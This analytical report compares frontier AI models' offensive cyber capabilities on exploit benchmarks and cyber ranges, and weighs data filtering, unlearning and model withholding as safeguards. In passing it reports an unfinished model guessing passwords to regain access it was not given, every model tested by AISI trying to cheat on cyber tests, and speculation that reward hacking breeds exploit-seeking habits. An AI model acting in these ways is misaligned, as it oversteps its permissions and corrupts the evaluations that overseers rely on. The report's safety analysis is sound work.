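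Models can also differ considerably in cyber skill. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on AISI's expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both general models from leading developers, were about 23 points apart.

Improving at one hacking skill doesn't guarantee improving at another. Opus 4.8 built more Firefox exploits than Opus 4.7 did, but Anthropic found the two roughly equal at finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software. Opus 4.7 even reached the second-highest grade on three targets, which Opus 4.8 never did. The security startup AISLE similarly claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

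General ability therefore predicts hacking skill reasonably well across models released over several years, but much less well when comparing two models released around the same time.

### Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5

A comparison within one company is more informative. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company "intentionally avoided" training Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and that Opus 5 improved at them anyway by becoming more capable in general. Anthropic ran both on the same tests as Mythos 5 with the safeguards off.

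Besides ExploitBench, the comparison uses three tests:

- **Firefox 147** gives a model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine, and asks it to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret. The browser's outer defences are missing.
- **OSS-Fuzz** gives a model a way into a fully updated open-source program, with no hints, and asks it to find a flaw and take it as far as it can towards full control.
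- **CyScenarioBench**, made by the security company Irregular, asks a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network with defensive monitoring and simulated employees.

The last column shows how much of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was covered by Opus 5.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
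| Firefox 147: attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top grade | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 4.8 almost certainly scored on 38.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, not the 61.5% given in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5. The card for Opus 4.8 gives 61.5% as the share of targets on which the model scored nothing. The CyScenarioBench results cover only nine challenges, and Epoch AI lists lower scores from an earlier announcement, 16.6% for Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Mythos 5.

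Opus 5 almost caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws. It was far better than Opus 4.8 at exploiting them, but still well behind Mythos 5. These results are close to what one would expect from the overlap with programming.

In the Firefox tests, all three models usually reached register control, which means they could control values the processor was working with but could not yet run their own code. From there, Opus 4.8 went on to a full exploit about 13% of the time, Opus 5 about 60% and Mythos 5 about 98%. The models differed most in this last step, which is the least like ordinary programming.

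General ability can't explain the remaining gap. Anthropic combines many tests into an index of general capability, on which Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. If exploit skill followed general ability exactly, the two models should have built about the same number of exploits.

AISI saw a smaller difference between the models. It ran an earlier version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos 5. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

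A range named Doing Life adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has finished it. Opus 5 got to step 22 of 23, one step further than any other model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. Opus 5 also did not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has finished it, in three of ten attempts.

AISI and Anthropic were partly testing different skills. AISI built its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so getting through them depends heavily on planning and persistence. ExploitBench and the Firefox test depend much more on manipulating memory. CyScenarioBench fits this explanation less well, because it also tests planning and Opus 5 did clearly worse on it than Mythos 5. But it includes defences that respond to an attack, whereas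 nobody acts on the alarms in AISI's ranges.

Opus 5 may be about as dangerous as Mythos 5 to a company with a badly secured network once an intruder is inside, even though Anthropic says it gave Opus 5 no cyber practice.

### What Anthropic says about cyber training

Anthropic's statements about whether it trained these models to hack differ by model. It said that it did not "explicitly" train Mythos Preview to hack. It went further for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, saying that it had deliberately avoided training them on cyber tasks. In the introduction to the cyber chapter of Mythos 5's system card, Anthropic does not say whether it trained the model to hack. It describes that model's training data only in general terms, as public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models.

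How to interpret the comparison with Mythos 5 therefore depends on whether that model had cyber training. If it had none, all three models gained their skills as a by-product of general training, and something else must explain why Mythos 5 is better at exploits. If it had some, the gap between it and Opus 5 is a rough estimate of what that training added, which would be 36 percentage points on the Firefox test.

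Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks when training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, yet the success rate on Firefox rose by almost 44 points between them. This is the best available evidence that general training can produce serious exploit skill, and it would remain so even if Anthropic turned out to have trained Mythos 5 heavily on hacking.

This claim still rests on Anthropic's word. "Cyber tasks" is also a narrower category than everything a model might learn about security, because a model can learn a good deal about hacking from reading without practising it. Opus 5 learned from public web pages up to May 2026. By then, the public web included many explanations of how exploits work, as well as Anthropic's own detailed account of what Mythos Preview had done.

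The skill is still a by-product, since Anthropic didn't set out to teach it. But "general training" includes a large amount of security writing. A developer might get a different result by leaving that writing out, though that is a separate question from whether the skill appears by default.

### Size, coding practice, computing time and borrowed skill

Model size could explain part of the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, so Opus 5 is probably smaller than Mythos 5. Claude Sonnet 5, which belongs to a line of even smaller models, completed only 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges and built no complete exploits on ExploitBench. But Sonnet 5 is also weaker in general, so its results don't show whether its size or its weaker general ability explains the low scores.

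Size is a less likely explanation for the jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, because Anthropic charges the same price for both. This is weak evidence, since the cost of running models falls over time and a larger model could sell at the same price.

A more serious possibility is that Opus 5 learned to develop exploits through extensive debugging practice. It scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8 on FrontierBench, and the training that produced this improvement may have included diagnosing many memory errors.

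The blogger uberdavid suggests a less obvious route in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*. Programming exercises used in training are never perfect, and a model can sometimes get credit by exploiting a hole in the exercise instead of doing the work. Each success strengthens the habit of looking for holes. The blogger had no access to Mythos's training, so this is speculation, but it fits some of what Anthropic saw during internal use of Opus 5. In one case, an unfinished version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, though nobody had asked it to attack anything. Such attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic monitored, and they don't show where the model learned the habit.

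If either account is right, it explains the by-product claim more than it refutes it, because any developer that trains models heavily on programming would give them similar practice. But hacking ability would then depend on what the exercises contain, so a company that trained mainly on medicine or law could reach high general scores with much less of it.

More computing time per attempt could also raise the scores without any new skill. Anthropic partly controlled for this by giving every model the same 300 turns on ExploitBench, but a model can think for longer within each turn, and Anthropic extended the time limit from 5 to 12 hours to allow for that. It also ran a version in which models that stopped early got a message telling them to keep trying. This raised Opus 5's average only from 9.62 milestones to 10.14, so stopping early was evidently not what limited its score.

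Extra time seems to help Mythos 5 more than Opus 5 on the ExploitGym test. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six. This suggests that Mythos 5 is better at the hardest cases, where a first approach fails and the model has to find another. Each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so small differences on this test mean little.

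Opus 5 may also have learned some of its hacking skill from a stronger model. Anthropic says that Opus 5's training data included text generated by other models, but doesn't name them. If some of that text came from a Mythos model solving programming problems, Opus 5 could have learned ways of reasoning that are useful for exploits, even if Anthropic had removed every cyber task from training. This would affect predictions about rivals, since a developer without a stronger model's output to train on might build a model that matches Opus 5's general capability but is worse at hacking.

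A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, once with ordinary programming practice and once with other difficult work instead, and then compare the exploits each version could build. This would be extremely expensive at the scale of Opus 5. A series of smaller models could test the same idea for much less, but only if they could build some exploits or the testers gave credit for partial progress.

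## Whether the dangerous skills can be left out

General training can give a model serious hacking skill, but a developer might still be able to remove that skill or stop it from forming, and then release the model without it. Leaving the skill out matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't watch how people use them. It is also harder to make it last in these models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further and may bring the skill back.

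### Holding back Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, about a week after it announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that during training, the company experimented with reducing some of the model's cyber capabilities more than its other abilities.

Opus 4.7's general ability doesn't seem to have suffered. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* reports that it scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, notes that its general capability was almost exactly on the trend of earlier Claude models. He also gives its cyber scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and CyberGym, which tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a flaw in a large software project.

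| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Firefox 147: partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | – |

Coding improved while most of the hacking scores barely changed, as expected if the reduction worked. But Cybench scores were already near the maximum, and partial successes on Firefox roughly doubled. (Anthropic's later comparison with Opus 4.8 puts Opus 4.7's partial successes at 35.2%, still a clear rise.) The abilities that lead up to an exploit were evidently still improving. To measure the reduction's effect, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without it.

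Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 became much better at building exploits, even though Anthropic says it did not train either model on cyber tasks, so whatever limited Opus 4.7 did not limit them.

### Filtering the training data

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. A developer can filter dangerous material out of that text beforehand, so the model never learns it.

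The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with and without text related to biological threats. To remove that text, software first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms, and more than 90% of documents passed. A small classifier read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, about 8% of the total.

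When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer to a biothreat question separately, they did no better than chance, but they showed no loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

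However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable text could reverse this filter with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many and suggest that getting good training text may be harder. The biology text they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

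A filtered model can also use facts it is given. When the researchers gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. An agent that can search the web could make up for some of what the filter removed, although a person who can find the text by searching could also read it directly.

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text if only a few sentences are dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance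 on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for much larger models, though nobody can be sure the trend continues that far.

Maiwald and colleagues tried the same approach on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. Larger models are normally better at predicting what a mutation does to a protein. The filtered models got only 36% of that improvement for viral proteins, but 99% for other proteins.

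Training the filtered models on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so an attacker would have little trouble getting it. The researchers conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

### Unlearning after training

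Filtering requires a developer to decide what to remove before an expensive training run. Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains it to do badly on a chosen subject while staying good at everything else. In one method, RMU, the developer scrambles the model's activations on text about that subject and keeps them unchanged on other text.

The first results often look excellent. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a large drop in performance on questions about offensive cybersecurity, with little effect on general knowledge or ordinary computing questions. But the cybersecurity questions test what a model knows about hacking, and a model that fails them could still find a flaw by reading a program's code.

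The lost knowledge also comes back quickly. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a model that originally scored 64.8% on a test of biothreat knowledge and 38.9% after unlearning. Within 25 steps of fine-tuning, it regained about 85% of the lost points and scored 61.0%. After 100 steps it scored 64.5%. A newer unlearning method slowed the recovery but didn't prevent it, and the score after 100 steps was 58.4%.

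The likely reason is that training a finished model changes how it uses its knowledge more than it changes the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work that describes the change as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that are still there. In their own tests, they fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia text, and circuit breaking, a safeguard similar in principle to RMU, quickly wore off. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard by accident. The filtered models did not regain any biothreat knowledge when fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia text.

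The advantage of filtering depends on how finely the developer filters. Rathi and Radford found that restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after whole-document filtering. This 1.5-fold advantage is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found for their own document filter, though the two teams used different subject areas and models.

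### Why hacking is harder to filter out

The evidence on filtering out hacking material is much thinner. The most recent comes from Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters that the company Reflection released in November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company curated its training data to exclude offensive cyber material such as collections of exploits, malware source code, and practical guidance on conducting attacks.

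Beam still learned to hack. Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench, supplied 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy ones and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only one in the hardest grade. It did better overall than every other Western open-weight model in the comparison, but worse than the leading open-weight models.

This is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems. Elsewhere in the report, Reflection says its pretraining filter covers duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for particular harms to future models. Reflection may therefore have excluded cyber material only from later stages of training. It also didn't publish scores for a version of Beam trained without the exclusion, so we can't tell how much the exclusion lowered Beam's hacking skill.

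The pattern of Beam's results is also odd. Beam failed five of the easy challenges, while most of the models solved all or nearly all of them, yet it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. It may have missed out on some standard tricks but reasoned well about unfamiliar systems. Reflection had also trained Beam to refuse cyber requests, so the pattern could also be the result of occasional refusals.

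Filtering will probably work less well for hacking than for biology. One of O'Brien and colleagues' biology questions asks which of several viruses used to carry genes into cells can enter both dividing and non-dividing cells. A model that has never read the answer can't easily work it out. But nobody had written about the flaw in FFmpeg's table of slices before Mythos Preview found it, so a developer could not have deleted the relevant document. To find the flaw, the model needed to follow numbers through a program, which it can learn to do from almost any code.

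Filtering training data can remove a rare fact more easily than a skill learned from ordinary text. Suppose a dangerous fact appears in 200 documents out of a billion. A filter that catches 95% of those 200 leaves ten, and the model may never learn the fact properly. But suppose the model learns to trace values through a program, a skill useful for hacking, from 50 million documents of ordinary code. Deleting every text about hacking would leave nearly all of that code in place, and deleting the code would ruin the model's ability to program.

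O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction to explain why filtering out toxic text has worked poorly. They suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge found in few documents, but not a general tendency such as rudeness, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. Much of the ability to hack doesn't depend on particular documents either. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that the main source of cyber risk is "general-purpose reasoning and code synthesis", which remain after a developer has removed every example of an exploit.

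The two fields overlap, since hackers also rely on facts, such as which old versions of a program have known flaws, and biologists also have to reason about why an experiment failed. Filtering should therefore remove some hacking ability, most likely the specialist techniques that ordinary programmers never use. Avoiding cyber practice may have had a similar effect on Opus 5, and Mowshowitz thinks it partly explains why the model is weaker at attacks than Mythos 5.

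The hacking knowledge that a filter removes from an open-weight model is also easy to find again. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a model built for cybersecurity, collected 28,637 training samples from public sources, including hacking tutorials and write-ups of authorised break-ins, and added about 459,000 other documents. An attacker trying to restore that knowledge to a filtered model could start with the same websites. O'Brien and colleagues' hope that attackers will struggle to get good training text is therefore more realistic for biological threats than for hacking.

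### Whether removal disarms defenders

Zhuo and colleagues also object that removing the skill would be a mistake even if it worked. Defenders learn how an attack would unfold by attacking their own systems, and a model that can't build an exploit can't help them with that. Attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models or develop offensive tools themselves, so if responsible developers removed the skill from all their models, they would mostly take it away from defenders.

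This is a strong argument against removing the skill everywhere, but a developer could remove it from only the public version. Zhuo and colleagues themselves want to confine offensive agents to audited cyber ranges and use what the agents find there to train separate agents that only defend. Training such defensive agents may be difficult if the researchers are right about where hacking skill comes from, because an agent that understands a flaw well enough to fix it already has much of the reasoning needed to exploit it.

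Ordinary filtering is a clumsy way to make versions with and without a dangerous subject, because the developer would have to train the subject into a second copy afterwards. Some researchers instead try to confine the subject to one part of the model from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves certain parameters for dangerous material during training and sets them to zero at the end. This method also handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because unlabelled dangerous text still mostly changes the reserved parameters.

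*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects, each with its own module. A developer could switch on the security module for a vetted company and leave it out of the version for everyone else. If the developer published the weights without that module, downloaders would have to teach the model the missing material themselves. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method came close to matching separate filtering for each subject, and the separation improved as the models grew.

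The largest of these models was one-hundredth the size of Beam. The method also has the same weakness with hacking as filtering does. A module can hold what a model learns from texts about exploits, but most of the ability to trace a value through a program would stay in the shared part of the model. The public version might know fewer attack techniques and still be very good at finding flaws. Its developer would still need to block some uses or delay its release.

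## How far ahead the withheld model was

Keeping a model from the public prevents harm only if attackers can't already get the same help elsewhere. In April 2026 they could use Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and many open-weight models. Mythos Preview was far ahead of these at building exploits. The evidence that it was much better at finding flaws is weaker, and some evidence suggests it wasn't.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

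AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, so its results don't depend on Anthropic's word. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also ran the model on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

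AISI had been testing an early version of the withheld model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system, which the early version had failed to finish. According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing's partners received the newer version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out soon afterwards, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between six and three could easily be due to chance.

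These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might have got further.

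AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but AISI's tasks were too easy to show by how much. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time.

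Cheating may have inflated some of the scores. AISI later looked for attempts to break the rules of its cyber tests and found them in every model it checked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, so cheating probably doesn't explain its lead.

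### Building exploits

The largest differences are in exploit development. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 built two. Mythos Preview also gained register control, one stage short of an exploit, in 29 more attempts. This is good evidence that it was much better than Opus 4.6. But as Carlini and colleagues note, the test left out Firefox's sandbox and other outer defences, so it doesn't show that the model had 181 ways to take over someone's computer.

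Anthropic also ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and used a five-level scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third level, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the top level, where the attacker controls what the program does next, on ten fully updated programs.

ExploitBench tests models on known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, with the engine's standard defences on. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model achieved it, on two flaws and with the help of specially built software. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had once discussed a plan for exploiting one of the flaws with the person who wrote an existing exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan. Its exploit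 worked almost every time, unlike the published ones, and reliability matters to an attacker who may get only one try.

GPT-5.5 came much closer on ExploitGym, with 120 successes to Mythos Preview's 157. The main version of that test turns off the standard defences, so Mythos Preview's advantage may have been greatest when an exploit had to get past them. However, the two benchmarks also differ in their software and time limits.

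In one case, Mythos Preview found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate on shared machines, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI's index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. A model can therefore get a high rating for doing fairly well on hard tests, even if it never took the easy ones. Averaging a model's scores on all these tests would be misleading, because developers run their models on different tests and some tests are much harder than others.

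Epoch AI first adjusts scores on tests where a perfect score is impossible. The ExploitGym paper, for example, estimates that only 60–70% of the test's 898 flaws can lead to arbitrary code execution. Epoch AI therefore treats 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score, which raises Mythos Preview's score for 157 successes from 17% to 27%.

Epoch AI then plots the ratings by date and draws a straight line through the progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its rating about seven months earlier than the line predicts, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months early, with an interval of one to five. The best estimate of the gap between the two models is therefore about four months of ordinary progress, but the intervals overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller.

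The trend line shows how fast models had been improving, and a rival's model can also be ahead of it, as GPT-5.5 was. Anthropic's seven-month lead over the trend therefore did not mean it had seven months before anyone caught up.

The index also helps explain why some people thought the two models were equal. Several early comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The gap became clear on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench.

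Most of the tests in the index measure how well models build exploits, so the index is a weak measure of how well they find flaws. When Epoch AI compiled it, no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. Some Glasswing partners said the model was better at finding flaws than earlier ones. Companies using it recorded far more flaws that spring, but they were also spending much more on searching.

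### Whether small models could find the same flaws

AISLE, a startup that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, tested whether finding them required a model like Mythos Preview. According to Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small, cheap models with some background on what the code did. Each model got a single request and no tools.

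All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, in which a program copies data from the network into a space that may be too small for it. One of the models cost only 11 cents per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. OpenBSD numbers the data it exchanges and compares those numbers by subtracting them. An attacker can choose a number so far out of range that the subtraction overflows, and the computer treats the number as both below one limit and above a higher one. Only OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole flaw. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

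After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. If a model raised false alarms that often on ordinary code, searching 1,000 functions containing one real flaw would produce about 667 alarms. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because repaired code still looks a lot like the flawed version.

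The code-scanning company Semgrep objected that AISLE had already done the hardest part, finding the right code. In the OpenBSD test, AISLE had also told the models to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the entire file containing each flaw and asked them to find it, eight times per model. No model fully identified either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, where it picked the right function and explained part of the problem in two of eight runs. When given only the right function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time. Given only the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 explained the whole flaw once and most of it in the other seven runs.

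Semgrep's result is strong evidence that AISLE's first test was too easy, but eight runs are too few to rule out that a cheaper model would eventually find the flaws. A model with a 5% chance of success per run would fail all eight about 66% of the time, but would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 runs. Anthropic ran about a thousand searches on OpenBSD, for a total of under $20,000. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic could not have known in advance which search would succeed.

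AISLE followed up its first experiment with a simple scanner, described in Fort's *System Over Model*, that doesn't need anyone to pick out the code. The scanner has a cheap model read every file separately, note where outside data enters, and look for flaws. It then makes further requests to try to reject each finding. AISLE gave the scanner the full 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw and tried it with six models, three times each. The scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised only one false alarm in 18 runs on the repaired file. The checking stage removed most of the false alarms seen in the first experiment.

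AISLE next ran the scanner on about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The scanner flagged hundreds of possible flaws, and AISLE's staff reviewed the 30 to 40 ranked highest. Several were real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD had not yet decided. AISLE paid less than $100 in total to use the models that weekend, not counting staff time.

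This answers much of Semgrep's objection for the FreeBSD flaw. But AISLE wrote its instructions after Anthropic had published the flaw, and tuned them to find memory errors. A flaw found in a single file also might not rank among the top 40 in a search of the whole system. Fort gives no result for the harder OpenBSD flaw. The security blogger clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models (*System Over Model, Tested*). Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, though a second run complicated that result.

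AISLE's record on real software is harder to dismiss. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says the company and Anthropic were each credited with three flaws in FreeBSD over the same period. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, AISLE was credited with five flaws. Anthropic was also credited with one of them, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE has a commercial interest in this comparison, and public credits don't show how hard each company searched or what it had found but not yet disclosed. They do show that a small company without Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in some of the most heavily checked software.

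Fort does not claim that AISLE's system matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. The FreeBSD exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw had room for only about 304. Mythos Preview split the instructions across 15 requests. None of the small models suggested this. Some suggested other methods that Fort considered plausible, but AISLE did not test them.

### The experience of curl's maintainers

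Developers around the world build curl, a free program for transferring data, into phones, cars and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was offered access to Mythos Preview, but after delays he received a report from someone else who had run the model on curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that his team agreed with only one, which it rated as low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that were not classed as security flaws, and almost all of those were real.

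Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more confirmed security flaws. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools, and called the excitement about it "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that the model might do better on other software.

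Curl probably still had many flaws when Mythos Preview scanned it, so a lack of flaws is unlikely to explain the short list. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the project's next release fixed 18 flaws found in a community effort after the scan. One had been there since 2001, so Mythos Preview had missed it. Another 22 were due for repair in October, including one that Stenberg, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called "rather significant". By November the project had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026. The scan clearly missed flaws that other people and tools could find, but a single scan is a small test of what Mythos Preview could do. Newer models may also have found some of the 81, and others may be in newer code.

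In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 more security flaws in curl. Anthropic doesn't appear to disclose which model the service uses. The maintainers confirmed five as security flaws, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs (Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Most of the reports identified real defects but overstated how dangerous they were.

Anthropic had better results when it hired security professionals to check 198 of Mythos Preview's reports on other software. The professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. A model that can build an exploit can also use it to check that a flaw is real, so skill at building exploits makes its search for flaws more useful.

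### What attackers would have gained

For attackers, the difference in building exploits probably matters more than any difference in finding flaws. Suppose Mythos Preview finds 100 flaws in a set of programs and can exploit 40% of them, while a public model finds 80 and can exploit 2%. An attacker would get 40 working exploits from Mythos Preview and one or two from the public model. Raising the number of flaws the public model finds to 100 would give the attacker two exploits, while raising the share it can exploit to 40% would give 32.

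The AISLE and curl results therefore suggest that releasing Mythos Preview would have added little danger from attackers who could build exploits themselves and needed only to find flaws. They don't show that release would have been harmless. They also weaken Fort's complaint that restriction keeps defenders from tools they need. If cheap models can find flaws nearly as well as Mythos Preview, defenders lost less by waiting for it, although many would still have needed expert help to run a good search.

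The network tests suggest that Mythos Preview could help unskilled attackers more than experts. An expert could use Opus 4.6 for the first 16 steps and then take over, so Mythos Preview would mainly save that person time. Someone who can't continue alone would gain nothing from half an attack, so a model that finishes it could help them a great deal. Mythos Preview added less to this danger once GPT-5.5 was on sale, at least for attackers who could get around GPT-5.5's safeguards. Mythos Preview still had a large lead at breaking through the defences of a modern browser engine.

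That lead was short-lived. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that fixed tests no longer captured what the best models could do in realistic conditions. The same month, Anthropic released Opus 5, which completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts with its safeguards off. But the public version blocks exploit development, so its higher score doesn't mean attackers can use all of that capability. The marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview without restrictions now depends on how well attackers can get past those safeguards and how close the best open-weight models are to matching Mythos Preview.

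## How long a restriction lasts and what gets fixed meanwhile

A restriction on a closed model stops protecting people once attackers can download an equally capable model and run it without safeguards. Until then, defenders have time to repair software. The value of this delay depends on how long it lasts and how much defenders fix before it ends.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

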